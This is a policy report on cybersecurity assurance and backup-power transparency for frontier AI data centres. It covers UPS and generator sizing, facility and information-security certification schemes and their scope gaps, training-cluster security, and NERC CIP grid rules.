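# Cybersecurity assurance and backup-power transparency for frontier AI data centres

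## How an AI data centre is powered and controlled, and what assurance means

An AI data centre is a site whose main purpose is to train or run artificial intelligence models on large numbers of accelerator chips, the processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the arithmetic of machine learning. The sites behind frontier AI, the most capable current models, are among the largest single users of electricity. Developers now propose campuses of one to two gigawatts, according to the *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC writes and enforces grid reliability standards under federal oversight, but this document is non-binding draft guidance.

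What the operator of such a site should have to prove, and to whom, depends largely on the equipment in question. A diesel generator and a file of trained model parameters fail in different ways, and their failures harm different people.

### From the grid to the chip

*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a site drawing more than about 100 MW needs a connection to the high-voltage transmission network, while a smaller one could use local distribution lines. The site's main transformer lowers the voltage from above 100 kilovolts to between 13.8 and 34.5 kilovolts. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that route current and isolate faults, distributes this supply across the site, and smaller transformers near the computer halls lower the voltage to roughly 400 to 480 volts. The power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS),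 a set of batteries and converters, and through distribution units that divide it among the racks. Inside the rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts, and converters beside the chip lower this to less than one volt.

This layout is changing. A rack that draws one megawatt at 48 volts needs about 20,000 amperes, which is close to unmanageable inside a cabinet, so manufacturers are moving to 800-volt direct current (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). As a result, inspectors may find batteries in or beside the racks instead of in a central battery room.

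Each backup layer has to keep the servers running until a slower one is ready. Most servers can run for about 20 milliseconds without input voltage. In the common "double conversion" UPS, a rectifier turns incoming alternating current into direct current and an inverter turns it back, with the battery permanently connected between the two. When the grid voltage collapses, the inverter draws on the battery without interrupting power to the servers. Some operators save energy by running the UPS in an economy mode that bypasses both converters. It then has to switch to the inverter when grid power fails, which can take less than 2 milliseconds.

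The table below combines figures from NERC's draft with battery runtimes from *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a non-profit association of grid engineers. "Hyperscale" sites are very large and typically serve a single company. Tenants rent space at "co-location" sites.

| Layer | Time to act | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Servers' own power supplies | Immediate | About 20 milliseconds |
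| UPS batteries | Milliseconds | 1–2 minutes at hyperscale sites, 5 at cloud and co-location sites, 10–15 at sites serving financial firms |
| Solid-state transfer switch to a second live source | Under 4 milliseconds | As long as the second source is live |
| Mechanical transfer switch | 10–30 cycles (about 0.17–0.5 seconds at 60 hertz) | As long as the second source is live |
| Diesel generators | More than 5 seconds to start, then gradual loading | Until the fuel runs out |

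A mechanical switch takes far longer than the 20 milliseconds that servers can run without power, so without a UPS the servers go down even if a generator is already running. Reported battery runtimes may measure different things. Mohammadi and colleagues write that the UPS in a traditional site typically works for only a few seconds, probably because they count the time until the generators take over rather than how long the battery could last. A rule that only required "a UPS" would not specify which of these times the operator had to show.

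A data centre takes longer to return to the grid than to leave it. A site running on its UPS can return within seconds, but one that has switched to generators usually has to stay on them for 20 to 30 minutes, because diesel engines wear badly if they run too briefly or with too little load. This delay matters to the grid when many sites switch at once, as they did in Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026. Henry's *Large Load Risk* reports that roughly 3,000 MW of demand dropped off the grid that day after a single line fault.

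Backup generators stand idle until normal supply fails. Behind-the-meter generation is a power plant on the customer's side of the utility meter that supplies the site directly, often all the time. *Data centers increasingly turn to off-grid gas* (Marshall, 2026) reports a count in which developers plan to build their own power for 30 percent of planned capacity. The machinery alone may not show which of the two a site has. Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2023) for a 3 MW diesel set lists the same model for both emergency standby and continuous data-centre supply for unlimited hours. The two uses differ in how many hours the operator runs the machine and under what permission, so an inventory of engines would need running records to tell them apart.

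### A 100 MW site, worked through

Engineers write N for the number of units needed to carry the load. N+1 means there is one spare unit, and 2N means there is a complete second set, ideally on its own path to the equipment, so that either set can carry the full load while the other is down for repair or has failed.

A site that draws 100 MW in total would need 100 MW × 5/60 hours, or about 8.3 MWh, from its batteries to run for five minutes. Two minutes would take 3.3 MWh, and fifteen minutes would take 25 MWh. The operator would install somewhat more, since batteries lose capacity with age.

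With 3 MW generators, N is 100 divided by 3, rounded up, or 34. N+1 is 35 machines and 2N is 68.

N+1 is an imprecise label at this scale. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generator independently fails to start one time in a hundred. A small site that needs three generators and has four would be short of power in about one outage in 1,700. The large site with 35 would be short in about one outage in 21, although by only 1 MW, whereas the small site would lose a third of its supply. Operators can limit the damage by dividing a site into blocks with a spare generator in each. If every 12 MW block had four generators and a spare, the 100 MW site would need nine blocks and 45 generators, and it would still be described as N+1. An outsider therefore needs to ask for the layout to judge how robust the supply is.

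Cummins lists the generator's fuel consumption at its full 3 MW as 796 litres an hour, within 10 percent either way. At that rate of 0.265 litres per kilowatt-hour, the site burns about 26,500 litres an hour and needs about 1.27 million litres (336,000 US gallons) for 48 hours, or roughly 1.15 to 1.4 million allowing for the tolerance. Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* for a 2.4 MW model gives 597 litres an hour, which implies a total of 1.19 million litres, within that range. Batteries could in principle replace the diesel, but they would have to hold 4,800 MWh, more than 500 times the energy needed for five minutes.

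The 48-hour figure is an assumption. *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* (Simonovich and Beato) gives the usual goal as at least 12 hours of backup power and water. Planning for 12 hours instead of 48 would cut the diesel to about 320,000 litres.

Two operators could truthfully report "full backup for 100 MW" and own quite different amounts of backup equipment, because companies often quote the power of the computing equipment alone rather than that of the whole site. According to NERC, the ratio of total energy to computing energy, known as power usage effectiveness, can exceed 1.3 at sites with closed-loop liquid cooling. At 1.3, a site with 100 MW of computing draws 130 MW. Backing up that load takes 44 generators, not counting spares, and about 1.66 million litres of diesel.

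### The computers that run the building

Operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical machinery, controls all this equipment. NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT to include industrial control systems, building automation and physical access control, so the door locks count as well as the switchgear. In a data centre, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from relays and sensors and lets staff operate breakers remotely. An energy management system controls when generators and batteries run, and a building automation system manages the chillers, pumps and fans.

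A fault in any of these can stop the computing without anyone touching a server, and a cooling fault would probably do so fastest. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Meier and colleagues point out that if the cooling trips and no redundant cooling takes over, the computers have to shut down to protect themselves. They add that the drives that run the pumps and fans may have different voltage settings from the servers, so a voltage dip that the servers survive can still stop their cooling.

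How much time the operator has is less certain. Vertiv says in *why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* that a high-power chip reaches its thermal limit in under a second once coolant stops. Vertiv sells the backup equipment it recommends, and the figure is surely a worst case. But the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, also lists shorter ride-through on battery power as a drawback of liquid cooling, along with the chance that one cooling failure affects several chassis. If the pumps are not on protected power, the servers may overheat long before a five-minute battery runs out.

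Now suppose the fault is deliberate. An intruder on the building network raises a temperature threshold or orders the pumps to stop, and the chips overheat and switch themselves off. Full batteries and ready generators do not help, because the electricity supply never failed.

It is hard to judge from public evidence how easy this would be. In *OT security*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, O'Brien (2025) counted 88 vulnerabilities published between December 2024 and August 2025 in the products of four large suppliers of data-centre OT, compared with 78 in the previous twelve months. Seven of those published in 2025 were rated critical. Some let an attacker on the network send commands, including changes to setpoints, that the software accepts without checking. Many of the systems are at least ten years old, and their communication protocols date from when building networks had no outside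 connections. These networks now usually have several, because operators want remote maintenance and live data.

These are counts of known flaws, though, and a supplier that looks harder will publish more of them. They do not measure how many flaws remain unfixed at any particular site, and they are an even weaker guide to AI data centres, which are likely to be newer than the average building. They support the narrower claim that an operator cannot treat the building network as safe merely because it is separate on the drawings. NIST's guide to securing OT, which is voluntary for private companies, is under revision, and NIST planned to release a draft for comment later in 2026.

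### What an outage costs

Security specialists separate three goals. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret. Integrity means that data and commands remain as their owners set them. Availability means that the service runs when people want it.

The most valuable thing to keep confidential at a frontier AI site is usually the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Integrity applies to the weights and training data, and equally to pump setpoints and fuel gauge readings. Batteries and generators almost exclusively support availability. A site with two days of diesel could still have its weights stolen, so evidence about its power supply is of very little use in judging how well the model is protected, and vice versa. OT, however, affects all three goals, since the same building systems may run the pumps and open the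 doors to the server halls.

The value of availability depends heavily on whether the chips are being used for training or inference. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is the running of the finished model for users. During training, the software regularly saves a snapshot of the model, called a checkpoint. After a power failure, the run resumes from the last checkpoint and loses only the work done since then. Such interruptions are routine in training because a single failed machine can stop the whole job. Meier and colleagues report that stops and restarts can happen tens of times a day even without a power outage. Inference has no comparable checkpoint to resume from. A user whose request fails loses the service, and the operator may have promised in a contract that this would be rare.

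Song and colleagues cite an estimate of what an operator would implicitly pay for a megawatt-hour to run different kinds of work. The figure for interruptible work, such as the main phase of training, is less than a tenth of the figure for on-demand work under a service agreement. The estimate is based on cloud-market prices, and a laboratory racing to finish a model might well put the cost of delay higher. Even so, it helps explain why some operators install none of the equipment in the worked example.

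Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that grid power at its Fairwater site near Atlanta is reliable enough for the company to forgo on-site generation, UPS systems and double power feeds for the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026) estimates the site's computing power at 636 MW. Microsoft describes the design as capable of 99.99 percent availability (about 53 minutes of downtime a year) at the cost normally associated with 99.9 percent (almost nine hours). Its statement covers only the GPUs, so it is unclear what protects the cooling, network and storage. Storage matters particularly because a checkpoint is useful only if it survives the outage.

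A rule requiring every AI data centre to own generators would therefore force some operators to buy equipment they have decided they do not need. Exempting training sites would be difficult because a site's use can change. Microsoft built Fairwater to move between kinds of work, and a hall that trains a model this month may serve users the next. Also, when a training run is spread over several linked sites, losing one can pause the run at all of them. It seems more sensible to apply the requirement to the services that must survive, and let operators show how they will keep those services running.

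### Requirement, evidence and assessor

In this report, assurance means evidence that a stated requirement is met, checked by someone entitled to judge it. In practice, the requirement, the evidence or the check is often missing.

The requirement has to be specific enough that an assessor can tell whether a site fails it. For backup power, it might be to "carry the full load for 48 hours after loss of the grid, with any one generator out of service", rather than just to have "resilient power". The arithmetic above shows what would satisfy this requirement, and the evidence might be a wiring diagram, fuel-delivery records and the log of a test in which the site ran on its generators. For the cooling controls, a requirement might be that nobody can change a setpoint from outside the building without a second form of authentication, and the evidence would be the network configuration and the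 results of an attempt to break in. The assessor could be an auditor, a regulator's inspector or a customer's engineer, but needs to have access to the evidence, understand it and be independent enough of the operator to give an unfavourable answer.

By this standard, most of what outsiders know about these sites is not assurance. Microsoft's availability figure is the company's own statement about its design, made without an assessor. Epoch AI is independent and works partly from satellite images and a model of cooling equipment, but it has no right to enter the sites and no requirement to test them against. The Cummins sheet is good evidence of how much fuel a generator burns, but it doesn't show whether a given site has filled its tanks.

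Evidence should go to those who bear the risk. A customer who rents computing wants to know that the service will keep running and that its model weights are safe. The utility, which owns the wires into the site, needs to know the size of the load and the settings of the equipment at the connection. The grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region, needs to know at what voltage the site will disconnect and how soon it will reconnect. A regulator needs enough evidence to decide whether the data centre's operator has obeyed the rules. The public, especially the neighbours, have an interest in the engines, their exhaust and their fuel.

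These parties often do not get what they need. Data centres and their suppliers commonly keep equipment specifications confidential. Meier and colleagues note that this makes it hard for grid operators to predict when a site will drop off the grid. Owners also rarely disclose how their demand varies over time. Sometimes the owner does not have the information. In buildings with several tenants, the tenants may own the UPS units, and NERC observes that the landlord does not know what the servers are computing. At Fairwater Atlanta, according to Epoch AI, the developer QTS built the site, Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips, and OpenAI is probably among the users. A rule for "the operator" would have to specify which of these companies it covers.

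There is also a real case for secrecy, because a diagram that lets an inspector find a single point of failure would be just as useful to a saboteur. The usual compromise is confidential disclosure, in which a regulator, utility or grid operator receives information that the public does not. But not everything needs to be confidential. The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, has put the data sheet for the 2.4 MW generator on its public consultation site as part of a data centre's permit file, including the engine's hourly fuel consumption. That figure seems unlikely to help an attacker much, whereas the passwords and network layout of the controller that starts the engine should clearly be confidential.

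## Certificates and audits inherited from ordinary data centres, to 2023

By 2023 a data-centre operator seeking to assure outsiders could choose between two kinds of scheme. Facility schemes cover the building, chiefly its power and cooling, while information-security schemes cover how an organisation protects data. Different professions wrote them for different customers, and neither kind fully covers the controllers that run the pumps and generators.

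Three facility standards are in wide use. The Uptime Institute's tiers date from the mid-1990s. ANSI/TIA-942 comes from the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), a US trade body. The third is the European series EN 50600, which is the basis for the international series ISO/IEC 22237.

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 is a type of security audit report devised by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of controls (individual safeguards) for US federal computer systems. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies that catalogue to cloud services that federal agencies use. Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53 and FedRAMP, but all four schemes are voluntary for a private operator unless it sells to the government or a customer's contract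 requires one.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | When | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime tiers | Design drawings, then the built power and cooling systems, then (optionally) how staff run them | Uptime Institute only | At one moment | A public list of awards |
| TIA-942 | Drawings or the built site, including cabling, fire protection and physical security | Firms licensed by TIA | At one moment | A public register of certificates |
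| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Building, power, cooling, cabling, physical security and operation | Commercial certification bodies | Usually at one moment, with later follow-up | Usually the certificate alone |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | The company's process for managing information risks | An accredited certification body | Full audit every three years, smaller ones yearly | The certificate and its stated scope |
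| SOC 2 | Controls over a system that the company itself describes | An accounting firm | Type 1 on one date, Type 2 over a period, often 6 to 12 months | The report, for customers who agree to keep it confidential |
| SP 800-53 | Controls on a federal system | An assessor chosen by the agency | Before approval, then continuing checks | The catalogue, but rarely the results |
| FedRAMP (as of 2023) | A cloud service, against a selection of SP 800-53 controls | An accredited assessor, after which federal officials decide | Before approval, then monthly reports and yearly tests | A public listing, with the evidence open only to agencies |

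Very little of the evidence is public. One entry in TIA's register covers a single data hall at Iron Mountain's Northern Virginia campus. It gives the rating (3 out of 4), the certifying firm, and award and expiry dates three years apart. Uptime Institute's *Tier & Operational Sustainability Certifications Terms and Limitations* (2021) limits each award to a named phase, room or module, and allows Uptime to revoke it if the owner applies it to other parts of the site. Most AI campuses grow one hall at a time, so an award for one hall does not cover those added later.

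### What a tier means for generators and fuel

A Tier I site has a UPS, dedicated cooling and a generator, but must shut down for maintenance. Tier II adds spare units. At Tier III, staff can take any component or any power or cooling path out of service for planned work while the servers keep running. At Tier IV, the servers also keep running if any one component or path fails unexpectedly.

The Uptime Institute explains that a site can reach Tier IV with only N+1 components if they are connected in the right way, so a tier rating gives customers information about layout that "N+1" does not. But the rating covers only single failures and does not rule out two generators failing to start together, as in the 100 MW example.

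Uptime's topology standard, which sets the tier requirements for power and cooling, counts the generator plant as the only reliable source of power. Uptime describes the grid as an "economic alternative". The number of grid connections therefore doesn't affect a site's tier, and a site need not have any.

Generators at the higher tiers must therefore be able to run indefinitely. Caterpillar's *Application of Cat® Generator Sets* (2013) quotes the clause for Tiers III and IV, which forbids any "limitation on consecutive hours of operation when loaded to 'N' demand". The international rating standard for generators allows an emergency-standby set about 200 hours a year, or just over eight days. In *Mission Related*, an Uptime Institute slide deck, Traver (2020) accepts standby ratings only at Tiers I and II. Capacity must also be counted at site conditions, since heat or altitude may reduce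 an engine's output. If they cut the output of each 3 MW generator by 5 percent, the 100 MW site would need 36 generators instead of 34 to carry its load.

Environmental regulators often restrict how long diesel generators may run, even when the engines are rated to run without a time limit. Uptime says that such restrictions do not excuse a site from owning generators that could run longer, so a Tier III site may be physically able to run on diesel for a month but have no legal right to do so.

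The topology standard requires a modest 12 hours of fuel on site at every tier, from Tier I to Tier IV. For 100 MW, that is the 320,000 litres calculated earlier. The award does not show how full the tanks are a year later, or whether a supplier has promised to refill them in a regional blackout, when hospitals want diesel too.

The GPU halls at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta have neither a UPS nor on-site generation, so they would not meet the Uptime Institute's (2021) description of even Tier I, the lowest tier. This does not necessarily mean they are badly designed. Uptime maintains that Tier IV is not "best" and that owners should choose a tier based on what an outage would cost them, which may be relatively little for a training run. Microsoft's figure of 99.99 percent availability cannot be converted into a tier, because Uptime removed all references to expected downtime from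 its standard in 2009.

An award's value also depends on its type. A design award covers only the drawings. For a constructed-facility award, consultants visit the site, compare the equipment with the drawings and watch tests, in the last of which the operator cuts the power. Uptime reports that builders execute more than 85 percent of designs incorrectly. Uptime sells the inspections, and the figure comes from its own experience, but even a much lower rate would be a good reason to distrust a certificate based on drawings.

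Uptime came to a similar view, and since July 2015 it has withheld the plaque and public listing for a design award from commercial data centres in North America until the finished building passes inspection. The change does not apply to "enterprise" data centres, which companies build for their own use. An AI developer that owns its training site might fall into that group, and could then still advertise a tier based only on its design drawings.

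Design awards now lapse after two years, and awards for operations after one to three. The award for the finished building has no expiry date and stays valid until the owner modifies the power or cooling equipment, according to Uptime Institute's *Award Terms and Conditions*. AI operators may well modify this equipment with each new generation of chips, but Uptime can revoke the award only after it learns of the change. Uptime also disclaims all warranties, including any that the site will run without interruption.

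### Why a fault-tolerant site can still be open to sabotage

Tier IV covers most human errors as well as equipment failures. The exceptions Traver lists include pressing the emergency power-off button, some fire-suppression releases and "intentional sabotage".

This exclusion matters more now that software runs so much of the plant. Tier IV requires the controls to respond to a failure without waiting for staff. Siemens, which sells building and power management systems, calls them pivotal to meeting requirements of this kind. Uptime's consultants review monitoring and automation, but they look for weak points, such as a controller whose failure would also stop the cooling.

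The redundancy that earns a site its rating may not protect it from an attack. Suppose a site has two independent cooling plants, each with its own controller. The site passes because either plant can carry the load if the other's controller fails. But both controllers run the same software and accept the same commands, so an intruder who steals an administrator's password that works on both can stop both plants within a minute.

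Uptime is fairly open about this limit in its documents. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Site Infrastructure Tier Standard* (2010), the volume on operations, excluded security altogether, on the grounds that internal compliance teams and outside regulators were responsible for it. It also warned that neglecting security would "add significant risk". Uptime has since revised that volume, and the scope now published in Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* includes physical security, on-site power production and battery performance, but not cybersecurity. O'Brien, of Uptime's own research arm, notes that many older building controllers cannot take security patches and are unlikely to support multi-factor authentication. Nothing in the published tier criteria would stop a site with such controllers from reaching Tier IV.

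The other facility standards cover physical security more fully but add little on controllers. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, the power part of ISO/IEC 22237 covers supply and distribution, emergency lighting, earthing, lightning protection and power metering. The series classifies sites by availability, physical security and how well they can measure their energy use. TIA-942 covers surveillance and monitoring as well as power and cooling, but TIA's *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards* assigns supply-chain cybersecurity to a separate standard, SCS 9001. TIA (2026) has begun an AI addendum to TIA-942, due in mid-2027, whose announced topics are cabling, cooling and electrical systems.

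### How an audit's scope can leave out the building

The information-security schemes can cover the controllers, since a building management system is a computer network, but only if the company includes them in the scope.

In a SOC 2 audit, the company's own management writes a description of "the system", and the auditor tests controls within that boundary against up to five sets of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security, which covers physical access to the building, is compulsory. Protection against fire, heat and loss of power comes mainly under availability, which the company can leave out.

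A company that rents space can also narrow the scope of its audit. Companies that rely on a supplier can use the "carve-out" method, in which the report names the supplier and lists the controls the company assumes the supplier operates, but the auditor does not test those controls. Under the "inclusive" method, the audit covers the supplier's controls too, which requires the supplier's cooperation.

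An AI developer might train models in a hall rented from a data-centre landlord. The developer's SOC 2 report would cover the security criteria for its training platform but exclude the landlord's controls. The landlord's own SOC 2 report, for "co-location services", would cover guards, visitor logs and cameras. The cooling pumps would be on a building network that a maintenance contractor reaches over the internet, and neither report's system description would mention it. Both auditors could correctly give favourable opinions, but a customer with both reports would have no evidence about the pumps.

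The landlord could have included them, since Schellman, an audit firm, advertises assessments of physical and logical controls over power, cooling and access at data centres. So a customer has to read the system description and the list of criteria, and ask about anything missing. The public cannot do this, because the full report goes only to customers and others who know the system well enough to interpret it. Some companies also publish a short summary, called SOC 3, which omits the tests and their results.

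Where the scope does include the building, a Type 2 report can reveal lapses that a tier award cannot. The auditor samples records from the whole period and can therefore find that staff skipped three of the year's twelve generator tests, whereas an Uptime inspector watches the generators start on one day. However, the inspector can see how the generators respond when the power is cut, which an accounting firm is unlikely to test.

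ISO/IEC 27001 leaves even more to the company. It certifies a management process in which the company lists its information risks, decides what to do about each, and records which of the standard's 93 reference controls it has adopted. One of these controls covers failures of electricity, cooling and other utilities, but the company may omit it with a justification. The auditor checks that the company follows the process. Two certified companies can therefore have very different defences, and neither certificate will show what sort of attacker the company could stop. The certificate's scope may also exclude the data centre.

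SP 800-53 is more specific. It has more than a thousand controls and refinements, from which NIST selects three baselines for systems whose compromise would do low, moderate or high harm. The moderate baseline requires an uninterruptible supply that lasts long enough either to shut the system down in an orderly way or to move it to a long-term alternative. The high baseline adds an alternative supply for extended outages, but this has to sustain only the minimum capability that the organisation needs. A training site with batteries and no generators could save a checkpoint, shut down cleanly and satisfy the moderate control, but it would not reach Tier I. For such a site, the federal rule is arguably more sensible than the tier standard because it is based on what the system has to do.

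FedRAMP has the strongest checks of the four, with an outside assessor, a government decision and continuing reports, but it applies only to cloud services offered to federal agencies. A developer that sells access to a finished model may need authorisation for the service that handles agency data, but that authorisation can exclude the cluster that trained the model. A developer with no federal customers does not need FedRAMP.

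### What the old controls miss in a training cluster

Even an audit with a broad scope would be only as good as its list of controls. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, examines whether those lists suit frontier AI. It surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It looks for places where their assumptions about network layout, points of enforcement and visibility do not hold in an AI training cluster.

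The analysis covers only sites with a single owner and a single tenant that train frontier models. This keeps the problem manageable, and the foundation acknowledges that inference and other ownership models would complicate it greatly. But it also excludes much of the industry, including mixed-use sites that involve several companies, such as Fairwater Atlanta.

Its most technical finding is that the network linking the chips in a training cluster has no points at which to inspect traffic. Conventional defences concentrate on the perimeter, where a firewall can inspect what enters and leaves, and on barriers between parts of the network. In training, thousands of chips constantly exchange intermediate results, and the volume of traffic makes inspection points hard to add. If 100,000 chips each had a 400-gigabit-per-second connection, they could exchange up to 40 petabits a second, and inspecting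 it all would take 40,000 devices that each handle one terabit a second.

Monitoring suffers for the same reason. Staff can disconnect a suspicious machine from an office network with little disruption, but isolating part of a training cluster may stop the whole run. The operator therefore has to weigh a possible intrusion against the certain loss of computing time. The foundation also finds no common vocabulary for incidents such as theft of weights or sabotage of a training run, which makes response plans and reporting rules difficult to write.

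Another gap involves the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in each server through which staff can restart the machine or replace its firmware remotely, even when the main processor is off. Together with the software that schedules jobs and configures the network, these controllers reach every machine in the cluster, so one compromise can spread widely. The foundation recommends isolating them and protecting them as strictly as the organisation's most privileged systems. Much as with the building controls, a remote-maintenance channel has control over everything but less protection than the servers it manages.

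The supply chain adds to the problem because accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the operator has to trust, and only a few companies make them. A developer that needs a hundred thousand scarce accelerators has much less leverage to demand a security review than a bank buying ordinary servers, which can threaten to go elsewhere if a supplier refuses.

The finding about checkpoints is probably the most important one for power supply. A checkpoint is used for recovery, but it is also a portable copy of the model, and the foundation judges that existing standards do not adequately cover its integrity or who may access it. An operator without generators relies more heavily on checkpoints, and may want copies at a second site in case the first loses power. Each extra copy could be stolen, so a decision about backup power can move the risk from availability to confidentiality,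 and no facility certificate would show the change.

The foundation also argues that state-backed attackers make physical security and operational technology more important, and that outside classified facilities, data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against emanations. These are electromagnetic and other signals that equipment gives off, and a nearby listener may be able to reconstruct data from them. SP 800-53 contains a control for emanations, but NIST includes it in none of the three baselines, so an organisation has to add it itself.

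The foundation still considers the old standards effective in the settings they were written for, and regards many of their controls as foundational. That seems right, since a training site still needs locked doors, patched software and a list of who has access. The foundation compared documents with a type of architecture and did not inspect any sites, so its work shows only what an auditor following these standards might fail to ask. Some developers may already do much more than the standards require, but outsiders have no agreed way to check.

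As a remedy, the foundation proposes control overlays, documents that adapt a general catalogue of controls to one kind of system. An operator would start from the high baseline of SP 800-53, mark the controls that do not work inside an accelerator network, specify substitutes and add what is missing. This is quicker than writing a new standard, and assessors already know the catalogue. Overlays would not settle who should do the assessing, and the additions would need as much care as the substitutions, because the baselines have a gap on emanations. NIST is taking a similar approach. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft published in July, builds on earlier overlays for high-performance computing.

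## The grid's cybersecurity rules and where they stop, 2008 to 2024

Electricity companies in the United States have worked under mandatory cybersecurity rules since 2008. The rules cover the controllers that run physical machinery, which a company cannot exclude as it can from a SOC 2 report. But a data centre with its own 400 MW power plant can fall entirely outside these rules.

The grid's cybersecurity rules are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards (NERC CIP). Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, each standard becomes binding only when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, approves it. FERC can also enforce the standards itself.

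The duties fall on companies in NERC's registry, which lists them by what they do for the grid. They include owners and operators of power stations and transmission lines, the bodies that balance supply and demand, and some local distribution companies. No company has ever had to register because it buys electricity, however much it buys. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), FERC puts the number of US entities subject to the CIP standards at about 1,673.

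### How a control system gets its rating

The early standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical. In 2009 NERC's chief security officer, Michael Assante, complained that only 29 percent of the power-station owners and operators that responded to a survey had identified at least one critical asset. NERC later replaced this self-assessment with fixed criteria, which took effect in 2016 and remain in force as CIP-002-5.1a.

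Under CIP-002, a company lists every computer system whose loss or misuse could harm the grid's operation within 15 minutes. It must then rate each one as high, medium or low impact without taking redundancy into account. This is sensible for security because one stolen password may also work on the spare, as with the two cooling plants in the Tier IV example.

High-impact systems are those at the major control centres that run the grid in real time. Medium-impact systems include those at large substations and, according to the compliance consultancy Certrec, at power stations of 1,500 MW or more. They also include systems that automatically disconnect 300 MW or more of customer demand to prevent the grid from collapsing. Everything else on the list is low impact, which FERC says describes most systems.

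The 1,500 MW threshold is less strict than it looks because it covers only shared systems that could disrupt 1,500 MW within 15 minutes. The owner of a 2,000 MW station can keep all its controls at low impact by splitting the units into two groups with separate computers. That may be good engineering, since an intruder has to break into both groups to disrupt the whole station, but it also exempts the owner from most of the rules.

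FERC (2026) approved a revised version, CIP-002-8, in March, but it is not yet in force. It changes how transmission companies rate their control centres, with a points system in which higher-voltage lines score more and the boundary between low and medium impact is 6,000 points. It cannot take effect before CIP-002-7, one of 11 standards that FERC approved the same day in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). Those standards update the rules for computers that share hardware. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives their start date as April 1, 2028. However, the formula it quotes, the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after May 26, 2026, seems to give July 1.

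### What the standards require

The rating determines how much the company has to do. The table lists the main duties under the versions in force in December 2026, except where noted. Some duties in the middle column apply only to systems with outside network connections.

| Subject | High and medium impact | Low impact (all under CIP-003-9) |
|---|---|---|
| Access (CIP-004, 005 and 007) | Background checks and training for staff, a defended network boundary, multi-factor authentication for remote users | Only necessary network connections, with a way to detect and cut off suppliers' remote sessions |
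| Physical protection (CIP-006) | Controlled and logged entry, with two different barriers at high-impact sites | Entry only for those who need it |
| Incident response (CIP-008) | A tested plan, and a report within an hour of identifying a reportable incident | A plan, tested at least every three years |
| Recovery (CIP-009) | Backups and a tested plan for restoring systems | No specific duty |
| Changes and weaknesses (CIP-010) | A record of each system's approved configuration and regular searches for vulnerabilities | Malware checks on laptops and memory sticks before staff connect them |
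| Supply chain (CIP-013) | A plan for judging suppliers' security before purchase | Only the controls on suppliers' remote access |
| Network monitoring (CIP-015, approved in 2025, with the first deadlines in 2028) | A watch for unusual traffic inside the network boundary | No duty under CIP-015 |

The CIP-012 standard protects data that control centres exchange. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the rules, gives July 1, 2026 as the effective date of the current version. The CIP-014 standard covers physical attacks on the most important substations.

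The low-impact column matters most for AI sites, since few on-site power plants would reach 1,500 MW. It has also changed the most. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023) explains that CIP-003-9 extended controls on suppliers' remote access to cover low-impact systems. CIP-003-9 came into force in April 2026. FERC has also approved CIP-003-11, which builds on the virtualization package and will come into force later. It will require companies to authenticate every remote user, protect passwords in transit and detect malicious traffic in either direction.

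FERC made the change because many small systems can add up to a large one. An attacker who took over the controls of twenty 100 MW plants could do as much damage as one who took over a single 2,000 MW station, and might find it easier. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, told FERC that the new standard still did too little. Haddad objected that it requires companies to detect intruders but not to remove them. FERC replied that low-impact companies already need an incident response plan, and that NERC was preparing further guidance. The reply is correct, but a plan with no deadline lets the company decide how quickly to respond.

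NERC acknowledged the wider gap in its January 2026 roadmap for the CIP standards. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, the roadmap describes a growing share of operational technology as important to the grid but outside the medium- and high-impact rules.

### Audits, evidence and penalties

NERC leaves most of the checking to six regional bodies, including ReliabilityFirst. Their auditors examine the main grid operators about every three years and other companies at intervals that depend on the risk they pose. Companies keep records instead of routinely filing proof that they comply with CIP-003, and FERC says auditors rely on those records to decide whether a company has complied.

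Each standard gives examples of suitable evidence. If a standard requires suppliers to connect only through a controlled route, an auditor might ask for the firewall settings, the list of authorised suppliers and the logs of their sessions, then pick a few sessions and ask staff to explain them. FERC estimates that the paperwork for CIP-003-11 would take each company 154 hours over three years and cost $14,938. Small companies would also spend about $19,000 each to implement the standard.

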